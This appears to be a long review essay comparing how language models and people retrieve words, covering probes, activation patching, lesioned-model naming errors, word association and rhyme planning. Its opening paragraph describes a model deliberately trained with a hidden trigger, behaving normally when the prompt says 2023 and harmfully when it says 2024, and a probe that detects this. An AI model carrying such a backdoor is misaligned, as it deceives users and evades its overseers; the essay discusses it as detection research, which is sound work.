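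Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues describe a model that its developers had trained to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. Researchers built a probe from the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe ranked a 2024 prompt above a 2023 prompt more than 99 percent of the time, which makes it useful for warning of harmful behavior. But the activations for the two years may differ so much that many other measurements would also have separated them, so the result reveals little about what makes the model misbehave.

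Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used it to study how Llama 2-7B puts split words back together. They took words that the model normally receives as one token and split them in two, such as "po" and "or" for "poor", and "err" and "or" for "error". Near the model's last layer, the activation for the split "poor" closely resembled the one for "poor" as a single token, but the model handled the split "error" badly.

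They then copied the output of the second layer's attention step from the "poor" run into the "error" run, at the position of "or", and let the model finish. Across 6,409 such pairs, this made the final activation much more like the other word's. The average similarity rose from about 0.43 to about 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that two activations point in the same direction. A complete switch would have brought it to 0.95. So in this layer, attention carries information about the first part of the word to the second. Copying the same step between phrases like "the cat" and "a cat", in which no word is split, had about an eighth of the effect.

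Patching provides stronger evidence than a lens or a probe because it changes the model's state and measures the effect. But the numbers that researchers copy may carry more information than they intend to test. And if removing a piece of information from one place makes no difference, the model may still have been using it, because transformers often hold the same information in several places.

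### What early, middle and late layers do

The early layers assemble words from their pieces. In twelve models, Busigin and Pinter found that attention delivered the first piece of a word and the MLP combined it with the second. This took up between the first 6 and 30 percent of the layers. When they gave a model "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", it continued with tokens like "technology", as it would after the whole word. But when they split the word into "advance" and "d", the assembly failed, and the model continued with "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

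Candidates for the next token appear in these layers too. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models as they continued sentences from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top candidate was one of the ten most common tokens, such as "the" or a comma, more than 75 percent of the time. Later layers replaced about 80 percent of these early candidates, and only about a third of the model's final choices were among the ten most common tokens. Because the lens is trained on text, it could have supplied the common tokens itself. To test this, the researchers trained another lens on the most common token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early layers.

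This seems to conflict with the finding that up to 35 percent of output tokens already rank first in the early layers, but some of those are probably common tokens that the model would have favoured anyway. When the output token was a word like "the" or "a", it first reached the top rank around layer 5 of 32 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20.

Lombardo and colleagues divide the layers into three parts. In the first fifth, the models build a set of candidates. In the middle three-fifths, one candidate gradually pulls ahead, though the plain logit lens still finds it at only 3 to 10 percent of positions. In the last fifth, the models convert that candidate into the format that the scoring step needs, and the lens finds it at 30 to 50 percent of positions. Deeper models mostly have a longer middle part. Lombardo and colleagues based this division on correlations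 and did not use patching to confirm what each part does.

Gupta and colleagues used patching on multiple-choice questions. They had a model judge whether a text was positive or negative, then copied its activation into a run where it had to answer A, B, C or D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the activation at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late one. So somewhere between those layers, the activation comes to determine which kinds of answer are possible, and after that the model can no longer adapt it to the question.

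None of this looks much like Levelt's sequence, in which a speaker has a concept before she has any words for it. In these models, possible next words appear while the layers are still identifying the previous words. But a lens shows each layer only as a list of likely next tokens, which makes every layer look like a stage of word retrieval. Such a list would be a poor way to find something more like a message, if a layer contained one.

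### Whether the training task limits the computation

Some people think that the way a model produces text settles the question. *What Could the Model Have Said?* is an exercise in which students at the University of Southern California look up the probabilities that a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, gives to possible next words. They then replace one word in a sentence and see the rest come out differently. The exercise concludes that the model selects each word from a distribution instead of generating it through any deeper process of understanding, and that coherent text is "not evidence of a plan".

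The second point is right. Coherent text could come from a plan or from a series of good local choices. But the probabilities aren't evidence against a plan either. A speaker who plans to praise her colleague might begin with "he", "our" or "everyone", so even the best possible prediction of her first word would give several words some probability. USC's students see the result of the scoring step, but the disagreement is about how the model arrives at the scores.

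Next-token training doesn't settle how a model calculates its probabilities. For each token, the model receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "sheep" and the model gave that a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.51. If it continues with "llama", to which the model gave 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. Since the penalty depends only on the probabilities, two models that always give the same probabilities get the same penalty, however they calculate them. A model could complete "36 + 57 =" by storing the answer or by adding the digits and carrying the one. Adding would work much better on sums that weren't in the training text, so training on enough different sums can favour it.

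*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that prediction shaped the model but need not describe what goes on inside it. Similarly, evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. The essay adds that brains also learn by predicting what they will sense next. That theory of the brain is controversial, but the argument works without it.

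The essay's example is a study of how Anthropic's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to track how many characters the line already has and compare that with how many will fit. Researchers found that it represents these quantities as positions along spirals in six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating one spiral against another. A simple table of which token tends to follow which could not do this. The example therefore refutes the idea that models only associate words with one another, but it doesn't show that they contain anything like a message, because everything the model works out here serves to predict the next token.

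Training can reward a model for computing more than it needs to predict the next word, which bears directly on the claim that models reproduce only word retrieval. Attention lets later positions use the activations at earlier ones, so when a model predicts a word badly at the end of a paragraph, training can change what it computes at the beginning. Information that doesn't help with the next token but helps with one fifty tokens later also reduces the average penalty, so the name "next-token prediction" is misleading if it suggests that training rewards only what helps with the next token.

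These arguments show that a model trained this way could contain something that guides many words at once, but not that any model does. Training may instead produce a shortcut that predicts nearly as well, and it doesn't favor anything that makes no difference to the predictions.

### What later training changes

Companies first train a chatbot's model to predict the next token in existing text. They then usually train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and receives a score for each. The score may reflect what people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable.

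The layers, softmax and the loop stay the same, but the probabilities now reflect which continuations tend to earn a high score, rather than how existing text would continue. Because the score is for the whole answer, training raises or lowers the probability of an opening sentence according to how the answer turns out. This more directly favours early words that suit what comes later, although a model could also learn openings that usually work without representing where each one leads.

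Marklová and colleagues accept that this later training produces behaviour that looks intentional, but they say the goals are imposed from outside and attribute any intentions to the character the model plays. The effect they measured does not depend on the training. The gap between writing and rating was 1.8 to 2.1 times the gap between two writing requests in the two models without it, and 1.5 to 2.1 times in the three models with it.

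## Naming failures in models and in people

Much of what psychologists know about how people retrieve words comes from studying their errors. A patient with aphasia may call a cat a "dog", a "mat" or a non-word, and each kind of error points to a different step in speaking. If language models make the same kinds of errors on the same words, that is some evidence that they retrieve words as people do. The tip-of-the-tongue argument depends on a more specific failure, in which a speaker has the concept but cannot produce its name. Researchers have looked for this failure in models too.

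### Picture naming in a damaged model

A model that accepts images names most everyday objects correctly, so researchers who want to study its errors have to cause them. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, did this to LLaVA 1.6, a model with 40 layers and 13 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They chose one layer, picked between 10 and 100 percent of its units, and changed each of their weights w to

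w′ = w(1 + ε)

Here ε is a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and a wider curve does more damage. The damaged model then named the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test, a standard test for aphasia. It repeated the test with 50 sets of random numbers for every combination of layer, amount and strength of noise, making about 37 million attempts in total. The human answers came from 88 people with lasting aphasia after a stroke, most of whom took the test many times.

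An earlier paper from the same group, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), found that noise could make a model reproduce the mix of errors of individual stroke survivors. But a model could match that mix while making its errors on different pictures, so Yang and colleagues tested whether patients and the model had trouble with the same ones. For each kind of response, they correlated how often patients gave it to each picture with how often the model did.

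| Response | Example for a picture of a cat | Correlation across pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | "cat" | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | "spoon" | 0.44 |
| No response | | 0.42 |
| Word related in both meaning and sound | "rat" | 0.41 |
| Non-word that resembles the name | "gat" | 0.35 |
| Word related in meaning | "dog" | 0.32 |
| Word similar in sound | "mat" | 0.11 |
| Non-word unlike the name | "flurb" | 0.08 |

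The last two correlations were not reliably different from zero, roughly as the researchers had predicted. They expected the model to match patients on errors of meaning but not on errors that depend on sound, because a language model has no step that assembles the sounds of a word. They conclude that finding a word and assembling its sounds are separate steps in people, as in Dell's model. Dell built those two steps into his model, but nobody designed LLaVA to have or lack either, which makes this result more interesting than another success for a purpose-built model.

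The non-words that resemble the name do not fit this explanation well. In Dell's theory, "gat" for "cat" is a failure to assemble sounds, so a model that never assembles sounds should not produce such errors on the same pictures as patients. The researchers had made no prediction about these non-words, but after seeing the result they proposed that a word which is hard to retrieve tends to come out garbled, while an error like "mat" depends on which other words sound similar. They may be right, but they also accept that patients and the model probably arrive at these non-words by different mechanisms, and agree only because some pictures are hard for both. The same could be true of other rows in the table. Stethoscopes and microscopes were among the hardest pictures for patients and for LLaVA, and unfamiliar things with long names might be hard for almost any system to name.

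Errors involving similar-sounding words match the patients' better than the table suggests. The correlation for these errors reached 0.27 when the researchers added noise to layer 19. Choosing the best of 40 layers exaggerates the correlation, but the researchers count correlations of only 0.21 to 0.27 for correct naming in four smaller models as agreement with the patients. They analysed the smaller models only for correct naming, so the evidence for a contrast between meaning and sound comes only from LLaVA.

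Some of LLaVA's failures came from not recognising the object. It misidentified pictures of a ball, an iron and a rake, which patients named easily, and almost never recognised slippers. In Levelt's terms, these failures come before lemma selection. The same pictures tended to be hard for the model and the patients, but leaving aside missing answers, their most common kinds of error did not match on any picture. The study shows a moderate overlap in which words are hard to produce, but it gives no strong reason to think that the overlap comes from a shared way of retrieving them.

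### Predicting brain damage from a model's errors

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, tried to connect LLaVA's errors to places in the brain. Of the 410 stroke patients in their database, 214 had the records needed for picture naming and 184 had those needed for a sentence-completion test. They used these patients' data to derive formulas that estimate, from a person's mix of errors, how much damage the stroke did to each of 24 brain regions involved in language. For naming, the best formula accounted for 26 percent of the differences between patients.

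They then added noise to LLaVA and put its mix of errors into the formulas to estimate a corresponding brain injury. They compared this estimate with the average injury of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's. The estimate resembled these patients' injuries more than those of five random patients in 67 percent of 1,987 damaged versions of the model for naming, and in 68 percent of 2,228 for sentence completion. Chance would give about 50 percent. On average, the estimate's correlation with the matched patients' injuries was higher than with the random patients' by only 0.013 for naming, and by 0.071 for sentence completion.

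This comparison has a more basic problem than the size of the effect. The formulas had learned from these same patients which injuries go with which errors. Given any mix of errors that patients commonly make, even an invented one, they would return an injury like those patients had. So the result shows that the formulas work to some extent and that LLaVA's errors fall within the human range, but not that any layer does the work of a brain region. The same problem applies to the finding that, for versions with mostly errors of meaning, the formulas estimated injuries in the brain pathway that researchers associate with meaning, since that association came from the patients.

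The differences that Fridriksson and colleagues report are more informative. Errors of sound were much rarer in LLaVA than in patients, as we would expect of a program that writes in tokens. Silence also seems to have different causes: a patient who says nothing is often still trying to name the picture, while LLaVA's silences occurred mostly under extreme noise, when its whole ability to generate text may have collapsed.

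### Word association and lists of words

Other researchers give healthy people and undamaged models tasks in which they retrieve words but have hardly any message to express. One such task is word association, in which people say the first word that a cue brings to mind. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) took 490 cues, each already answered by about 100 people, and gave each cue to three models 100 times. People gave 30 different first answers to "beach", and 47 percent of people said "sand". Mistral-7B gave 17 different answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave four, and Qwen2.5-32B said "sand" every time.

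People averaged 38.4 different answers per cue, and the three models averaged 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4. Doubling the temperature made Mistral's answers almost as varied as people's, but much less like the ones people give. Like people, the models tended to answer a rare word with a more common one, and an abstract word with a more concrete one.

Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, ran a larger version with GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and more than 12,000 cues. The models came close to people in how strongly words were related. But their answers were less varied and their networks of associations were more tightly clustered, even though the researchers prompted the models each time to answer as a person of a particular age, gender and education.

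In a verbal fluency task, people list as many words as they can that meet some condition. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, used recordings of 106 people who had one minute to name words beginning with F. They asked 34 models to play each of these people, giving them the person's age, education and number of correct answers. The people produced 476 different words in total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 226, the most of any model that kept to the right number of words, and the newer Claude 4 Sonnet produced 74.

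These comparisons are not quite fair, because a hundred people have different vocabularies, formed by different lives, whereas a model asked a hundred times is more like one person who forgets each answer before giving the next. To find out whether one person is as repetitive as one model, researchers would have to test the same person many times. Qiu and colleagues partly addressed the imbalance by drawing each simulated person's answers from a randomly chosen model, and the mixture was still less varied than the people. But the models had probably been trained on much the same text. The results are good evidence that a model is a poor substitute for a population, but weaker evidence about how it retrieves any one word.

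Yang and colleagues assume that a model trained on text has no access to which words sound alike, but results from the F task raise the question of whether this is true of LLaVA. People more often produced F words that have many similar-sounding neighbours (a correlation of 0.38), and so did OpenAI's o3-mini (0.36) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.31). These models may simply favour short, common words, which tend to have many neighbours, and in several other models the correlation was close to zero. However, spelling carries a good deal of information about sound, and a large enough model might learn to use it.

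### From a description to a name

When LLaVA calls a cat a dog, we can't tell whether it identified the cat but failed to retrieve the name, or failed to identify the cat. Brown and McNeill avoided this problem with people by giving them a definition and asking for the word. This method, called a reverse dictionary, also suits language models well.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, asked Llama 3 70B to name everyday objects from their descriptions. The model named about 80 percent of the objects after one example of a description followed by its word, and 89 percent after 24 examples. To test whether it was only copying patterns from the prompt, the researchers paired one description with a meaningless label, such as a random string of letters, then asked about that description again. When this was the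 only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the object's real name, although the false label was still in the prompt.

They also found that descriptions producing similar activations usually described things that people consider similar. The correlation with human ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives every word one fixed list of numbers. When people had to say which of three objects was the odd one out, the activations predicted their choice 52 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for FastText and 33 percent for guessing. So reading a description puts the model into a state that reflects what kind of thing is being described. But the model also produces the name from that state, so the state may contain the word as well as the concept. To separate the two, researchers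 need cases in which the model fails to produce the word.

Cárdenas Piepereit looked for such cases in Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini, three models small enough to run on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. AI agents wrote two descriptions of each of 200 objects without naming it. Each model tried to name the object from its description. In a separate test, it had to match the object's name to one of four descriptions. One of the wrong descriptions was of a closely related object.

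| Model | Named the object | Failed to name it, but matched name and description | Failed both | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 30 | 65 | 27 | 78 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 148 | 33 | 5 | 14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 138 | 39 | 6 | 17 |

Because the matching test supplies the name, objects that a model could match but not name are not clearly tip-of-the-tongue cases, though they look like them. A model that passes the test understands the word when it reads it, as Brown and McNeill's students understood "sampan" once somebody had said it. The patients with anomia could do more, since they understood a picture without hearing its name.

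To test what the models had computed before naming an object, Cárdenas Piepereit ended each description with "This object is called" and took the activation at the last word. He compared it with the activations for the object's name and for ten other names, then scored each object by how high its own name ranked, giving 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. Guessing would average 0.27. In the best layer, the averages were 0.76 for Qwen2, 0.90 for SmolLM2 and 0.91 for Phi-3, so the state after a description resembles the state after the right name even though the name hasn't appeared. The scores hardly changed when he removed the part of the activation that most directly favours the name's first token, which suggests the resemblance isn't merely due to the model being about to write that token. But another method, in which the model itself puts an activation into words, stayed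 close to chance in two of the models and did only a little better in SmolLM2.

He then used activation patching on a prompt that asked for a name but had only the word "thing" repeated in place of the description. Halfway through the layers, he copied in the activations for all the words of a real description. The object's name became at least 800 times as likely as with activations from descriptions of other objects. Copying the activations for a whole description is almost the same as giving the model the description, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. A better test uses a closely related object for comparison. In that test, the name became 2 to 47 times as likely, depending on the model and the type of description.

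Copying only the activation at the last word before the name had little effect halfway through the layers. It made the name only 6 to 16 percent more likely than with unrelated descriptions, and did no better than copying the activation from a closely related object. Three-quarters of the way through, it made the name about twice as likely as the related object's activation did in Qwen2 and SmolLM2, and about 70 times as likely in Phi-3.

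Halfway through these models, most of the useful information still seems to be spread over the words of the description. It doesn't come together at the position where the model must produce the name until later layers, and by then the logit lens has begun to detect the name. In Levelt's account, a speaker assembles the concept before starting to retrieve the name. These experiments give no clear sign of a separate stage like this in the models, but they don't rule it out, because patching a single position can miss information that a model holds in several.

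The results are mixed for the objects that the models failed to name, which should be the most revealing. Cárdenas Piepereit paired each of these with a similar object that the same model had named. He then tested whether the model's activations for an object's description could be used to pick out its paraphrase from the paraphrases for all 200 objects. If a model has the concept and lacks only the name, the scores should be similar for named and unnamed objects. Phi-3's were, at 0.87 for the objects it couldn't name and 0.83 for those it could. SmolLM2 scored 0.78 and 0.93, which suggests that it had a poorer grasp of the objects it couldn't name. But that difference depended on how he analysed the data, and with only 30 pairs it could be chance. Qwen2 had too few pairs to draw any conclusion.

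He also compared how much a description raised the probability of the name in the two groups. In all three models, the effect was smaller for objects the model had failed to name, but it did not disappear. Phi-3 may therefore sometimes have an intact concept with a weak link to its name, which would resemble the transmission-deficit account of human failures, but the evidence for this is thin because it comes from 34 pairs in one small model.

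### Answers that a model recognises but does not give

People most often lose proper names, and there the evidence from models is stronger. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions whose answers are names: whom someone married, who wrote a book, which company makes a vehicle or which label a musician records for. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured knowledge as

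K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

The result depends on how the answers are scored. One method uses the probability that the model gives to each answer, and another asks the model whether the answer is true. The researchers compared these with a probe that reads the activations after the model has processed the question together with an answer. On average, the probe's K was 40 percent higher than that of the best score based on the model's probabilities, though the gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

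One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and its probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three of eight pairs. The probe, which used Gemma's activations, scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.47 and "BMW" at 0.02, and ranked the correct answer higher in all eight. For 9 percent of questions across the three models, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

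This bears on Tebbs's claim that a language model can never have the idea that it should have chosen another word. Whether or not a model has ideas, its activations can carry information that a word it strongly favours is wrong, as Gemma's did. The woman at the party similarly knows that "Dave" is wrong, but she can use that knowledge to avoid saying it. Gemma would usually have said "BMW" despite the information in its activations.

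The probe was also given the correct answer, which made its task easier. People recognise many names that they could not have recalled, and recognising a name doesn't show that they had the person in mind beforehand. The hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found is therefore closer to picking a name from a list than to searching for the name of someone clearly in mind.

### Later recovery, partial words and a sense of knowing

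Someone with a name on the tip of her tongue can recognise it, but she usually also feels sure that she knows it, can sometimes give its first letter or gender, and often remembers it later. A model's failures can be interesting without all of these signs, but researchers can test for each one.

Recovery is the easiest to test, because a model can write out its reasoning before answering. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original passage or answer a question placed directly after it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models at the time, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But without written reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when asked about them without the passage. When models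 built for reasoning used it, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they had missed, but at most 20 percent of the facts they didn't seem to have stored.

Each question needs only one fact, such as where the band Oasis played its first show, so there is little to deduce. Calderon and colleagues infer that the reasoning mostly helps a model find what it has stored, and they compare this to a person recovering a word by thinking of related things. Models also had more trouble when a question reversed the order of the original text, for example by naming the club and asking for the band. But reversed questions were no harder when the models could choose from four options, so they had evidently learned the link in both directions.

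Part of the gap between storing and recalling comes from the definitions. A model got credit for storing a fact if it succeeded on either of two tasks, but got credit for knowing it only if it answered all four questions, two in each direction. A model that reliably answered only three counted as failing to recall the fact. The surrounding passage also gives clues that may let a model guess. These choices make recall failures look more common than they would on an ordinary quiz, but they don't explain why reasoning helps so much more with facts the model has stored.

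Hints can also help models correct wrong answers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) adapted experiments in which part of a missing word helps people recall the rest. They took questions that 16 models had answered wrongly, supplied the first token of the correct answer, and let each model continue. Among answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. A random first token made the models less accurate. Gains tended to be smallest in languages such as Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. In people, too, a missing word's first syllable helped where its first sound alone did not, although a short hint might be weaker simply because it reveals less of the word.

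A hint can also help someone who never knew the answer. Asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and given the hint "P", a good guesser will say "Paris". The researchers therefore gave four of the models either the correct first token or a false one, such as the start of "London", that fitted the same kind of answer and that the model had rated about equally likely. The models changed their answers about equally often in both cases, but they continued the correct beginning more confidently than the false one in 60 to 67 percent of questions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. This is evidence that they had stored something about the answer beyond its general type, though in many cases they probably got much of the answer from the hint.

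Accepting the start of a name from someone else is different from knowing how it starts. A student who can't recall "sextant" may say unprompted that it begins with S. The closest equivalent in these results is that in about two-fifths of two Llama models' errors, the correct beginning was among the tokens ranked most likely. But a second-ranked token is an alternative start to the answer, not a fragment of a word the model has otherwise identified. A better test would ask a model for the first letter or number of syllables of a name it can't produce, and compare its answers with guesses about names it has never encountered. Cárdenas Piepereit planned tests of this kind but didn't run them. Even a negative result wouldn't necessarily show a deficiency, since models have no separate step for recovering a word's form.

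The sense of knowing is harder to identify in models. Sok and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were most evenly spread at the first token of an answer, and that this spread gave some warning of errors. Between a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the wrong one would have the more even spread 60 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the model. The probabilities therefore indicate uncertainty, but a person in a tip-of-the-tongue state is uncertain about the word and confident that she knows it. Evenly spread probabilities could mean either that a model has stored the answer and can't retrieve it, or that it never learned the answer. Asking a model whether a proposed answer is true, as Gekhman and colleagues did, doesn't separate these cases either, because the question supplies the answer.

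Since the 1960s, psychologists have asked people who can't answer a question whether they would recognise the answer, and then shown them several options. The same procedure would work on a model, and the facts that Calderon and colleagues collected already come with multiple-choice versions. If the model chose correctly more often when it had predicted that it would recognise the answer, it would have information about its own memory that its failed attempts did not show. Writing that a name is on the tip of its tongue would be very weak evidence of this, because that sentence is so common in the text that models learn from.

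## Planning later words and reasoning before an answer

A person who writes "an" before "accountant" must already know something about the noun. If a language model's activations also carry information about a later word, and that information affects the words before it, then something beyond the next word is guiding the model, contrary to the stage claim. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for calling this planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, with at least one other token in between (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write words that prepare for the later one (backward planning).

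In generating "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning without backward planning, in which the planned word also influences the words before it, because the model would probably have produced "is" whatever the capital was. Being able to predict a model's later words from its activations is even weaker evidence of planning, since a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is perfectly predictable but doesn't plan.

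### The "rabbit" couplet

The best-known evidence for planning comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The company's researchers gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

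The researchers used a second network to break Haiku's activations down into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a sound or the word "rabbit". Features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break after "grab it", before Haiku had written any of the second line.

When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line differs from the original right after "was", several words before the rhyme, so the planned word had affected more than the end of the line. The researchers traced "like" to the "rabbit" features, which had activated features for comparisons. When they suppressed both rhymes and added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Making the same change at any other token had no effect.

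They also planted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the planted word 70 percent of the time. Some of these lines led up to the word well, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", but others did not, such as "who tried to be helpful and green", which continued a poem about a bot named Claude.

This is strong evidence that a later word can shape the words before it, but weaker evidence about how often that happens. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan. Planting a word doesn't show how often the model forms a plan, because it tests only what the model does once it has one.

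The plan also differs from Levelt's message because sound came first. The need to rhyme with "grab it" narrowed the choice to a few words, and the rest of the line had to make sense of one of them. Human poets often work this way too. But the feature for the planned word seems to have carried some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling, because in one poem where the researchers planted "rabbit", the line ended in "a timid hare".

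### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In one task, the models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. In that model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and they activated other features that make "an" more likely.

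Switching off the features for the noun made the models worse at writing "an". When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying those features by five made it much better at writing "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models write by default. The features for "accountant" must affect "an" mostly through intermediate steps rather than by raising its score directly, because the effect became much weaker when the researchers held all the other features fixed.

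The model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that is less plausible for another of their tasks, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to subtract before it can choose between "is" and "are". Smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog". In both tasks, though, the model plans only one word beyond the next.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) changed the activation at the end of a question so that the answer shifted from, say, "eye" to "heart". All 23 open models they tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion weights, then wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. This result doesn't quite contradict the failure of the smallest Qwen models, because Maar and colleagues counted any shift in the right direction, while Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the article was correct.

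### Rhymes in other models

Rhyming requires planning over a longer distance, and the two studies disagree about it. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. When the researchers weakened the features for one rhyming sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is forward planning.

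To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, then had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model found the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the altered line did not set up that rhyme any better than the original did.

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they added this list of numbers to the activation at the end of the first line:

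v = 1.5 × (average activation for lines rhyming with "pain" − average activation for lines rhyming with "sick")

One first line ended in "reddish brick", and the model Gemma2 9B continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers added v to steer the model, it wrote "sun and rain" instead of "every trick". They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete the second line. If the earlier words in that line prepare for the rhyme, they should lead the model back to it even when it cannot see the first line. In every model they did so more often than chance, and steered lines led to the new rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

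This is the better test of backward planning, because Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model when it filled the gap, and the steering may have produced the new rhyme whatever the line said. But it doesn't show how early the preparation began, because "sun and" leads to "rain" even without the start of the line. In Gemma2 9B, the parts of the network that carry the rhyme forward mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features in the largest Qwen model that set up short phrases such as "in the night". Both studies therefore fit models that prepare for a rhyme only over the last few words. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". That may be true of short-range planning, but they haven't shown that every model plans a whole line, as Haiku seems to have done.

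*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) asked where the information about the rhyme comes from. Ma and Rui gave models a couplet whose first line ended in "fright" and whose second began "and hoped that". They then copied in, or "patched", activations from a run where the first line ended in "fear". If the patch worked, the second line might continue "someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line switched to the rhyme from the other run when they patched all the layers at one position.

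| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B resembled Haiku in using information at the line break. Around layer 30 of its 62 layers, the effect moved from the last word to the line break, and five attention heads (the separate units within an attention step) accounted for about 90 percent of it. The other models relied on the word "fright" itself while they wrote. Probes could also read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but those models didn't use that information.

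The experiment used only five pairs of couplets, and the prompt already contained the first words of the second line, so it couldn't show whether a plan would have changed those words. A model that goes back to "fright" may also do so early enough to prepare for the rhyme. The claim that models reproduce only the word-retrieval stage depends less on where the information is stored than on whether it affects the words before the rhyme.

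Two studies of small models found no planning of rhymes. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first reported that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced Anthropic's result. In one test, the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, after "And found a hidden passage". Adding a feature for "around" at the last position raised that word's probability to 0.457, but adding it anywhere else left the probability close to zero. According to a correction in July 2026, Haiku's plan was at the line break, not just before the rhyme as in these models. The same change at the line break did nothing in the small models. It worked only when the rhyme was the very next word, which isn't planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

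Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the "grab it" couplet to a version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line rhymes and makes sense, but the features favouring "habit" had no effect until the last token. Some of these features responded to the sound and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab", and together they were enough to produce the rhyme. The researchers could not have distinguished this line from a planned one by reading the text alone.

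### Computer code and ordinary text

Nainani and colleagues count a feature as part of a plan if it favours a particular later token and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. They applied this test to 60 short programming tasks that the same Gemma model had solved, and classified the model as planning in 13 and improvising in 11. The other 36 fitted neither label, often because the later token already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense.

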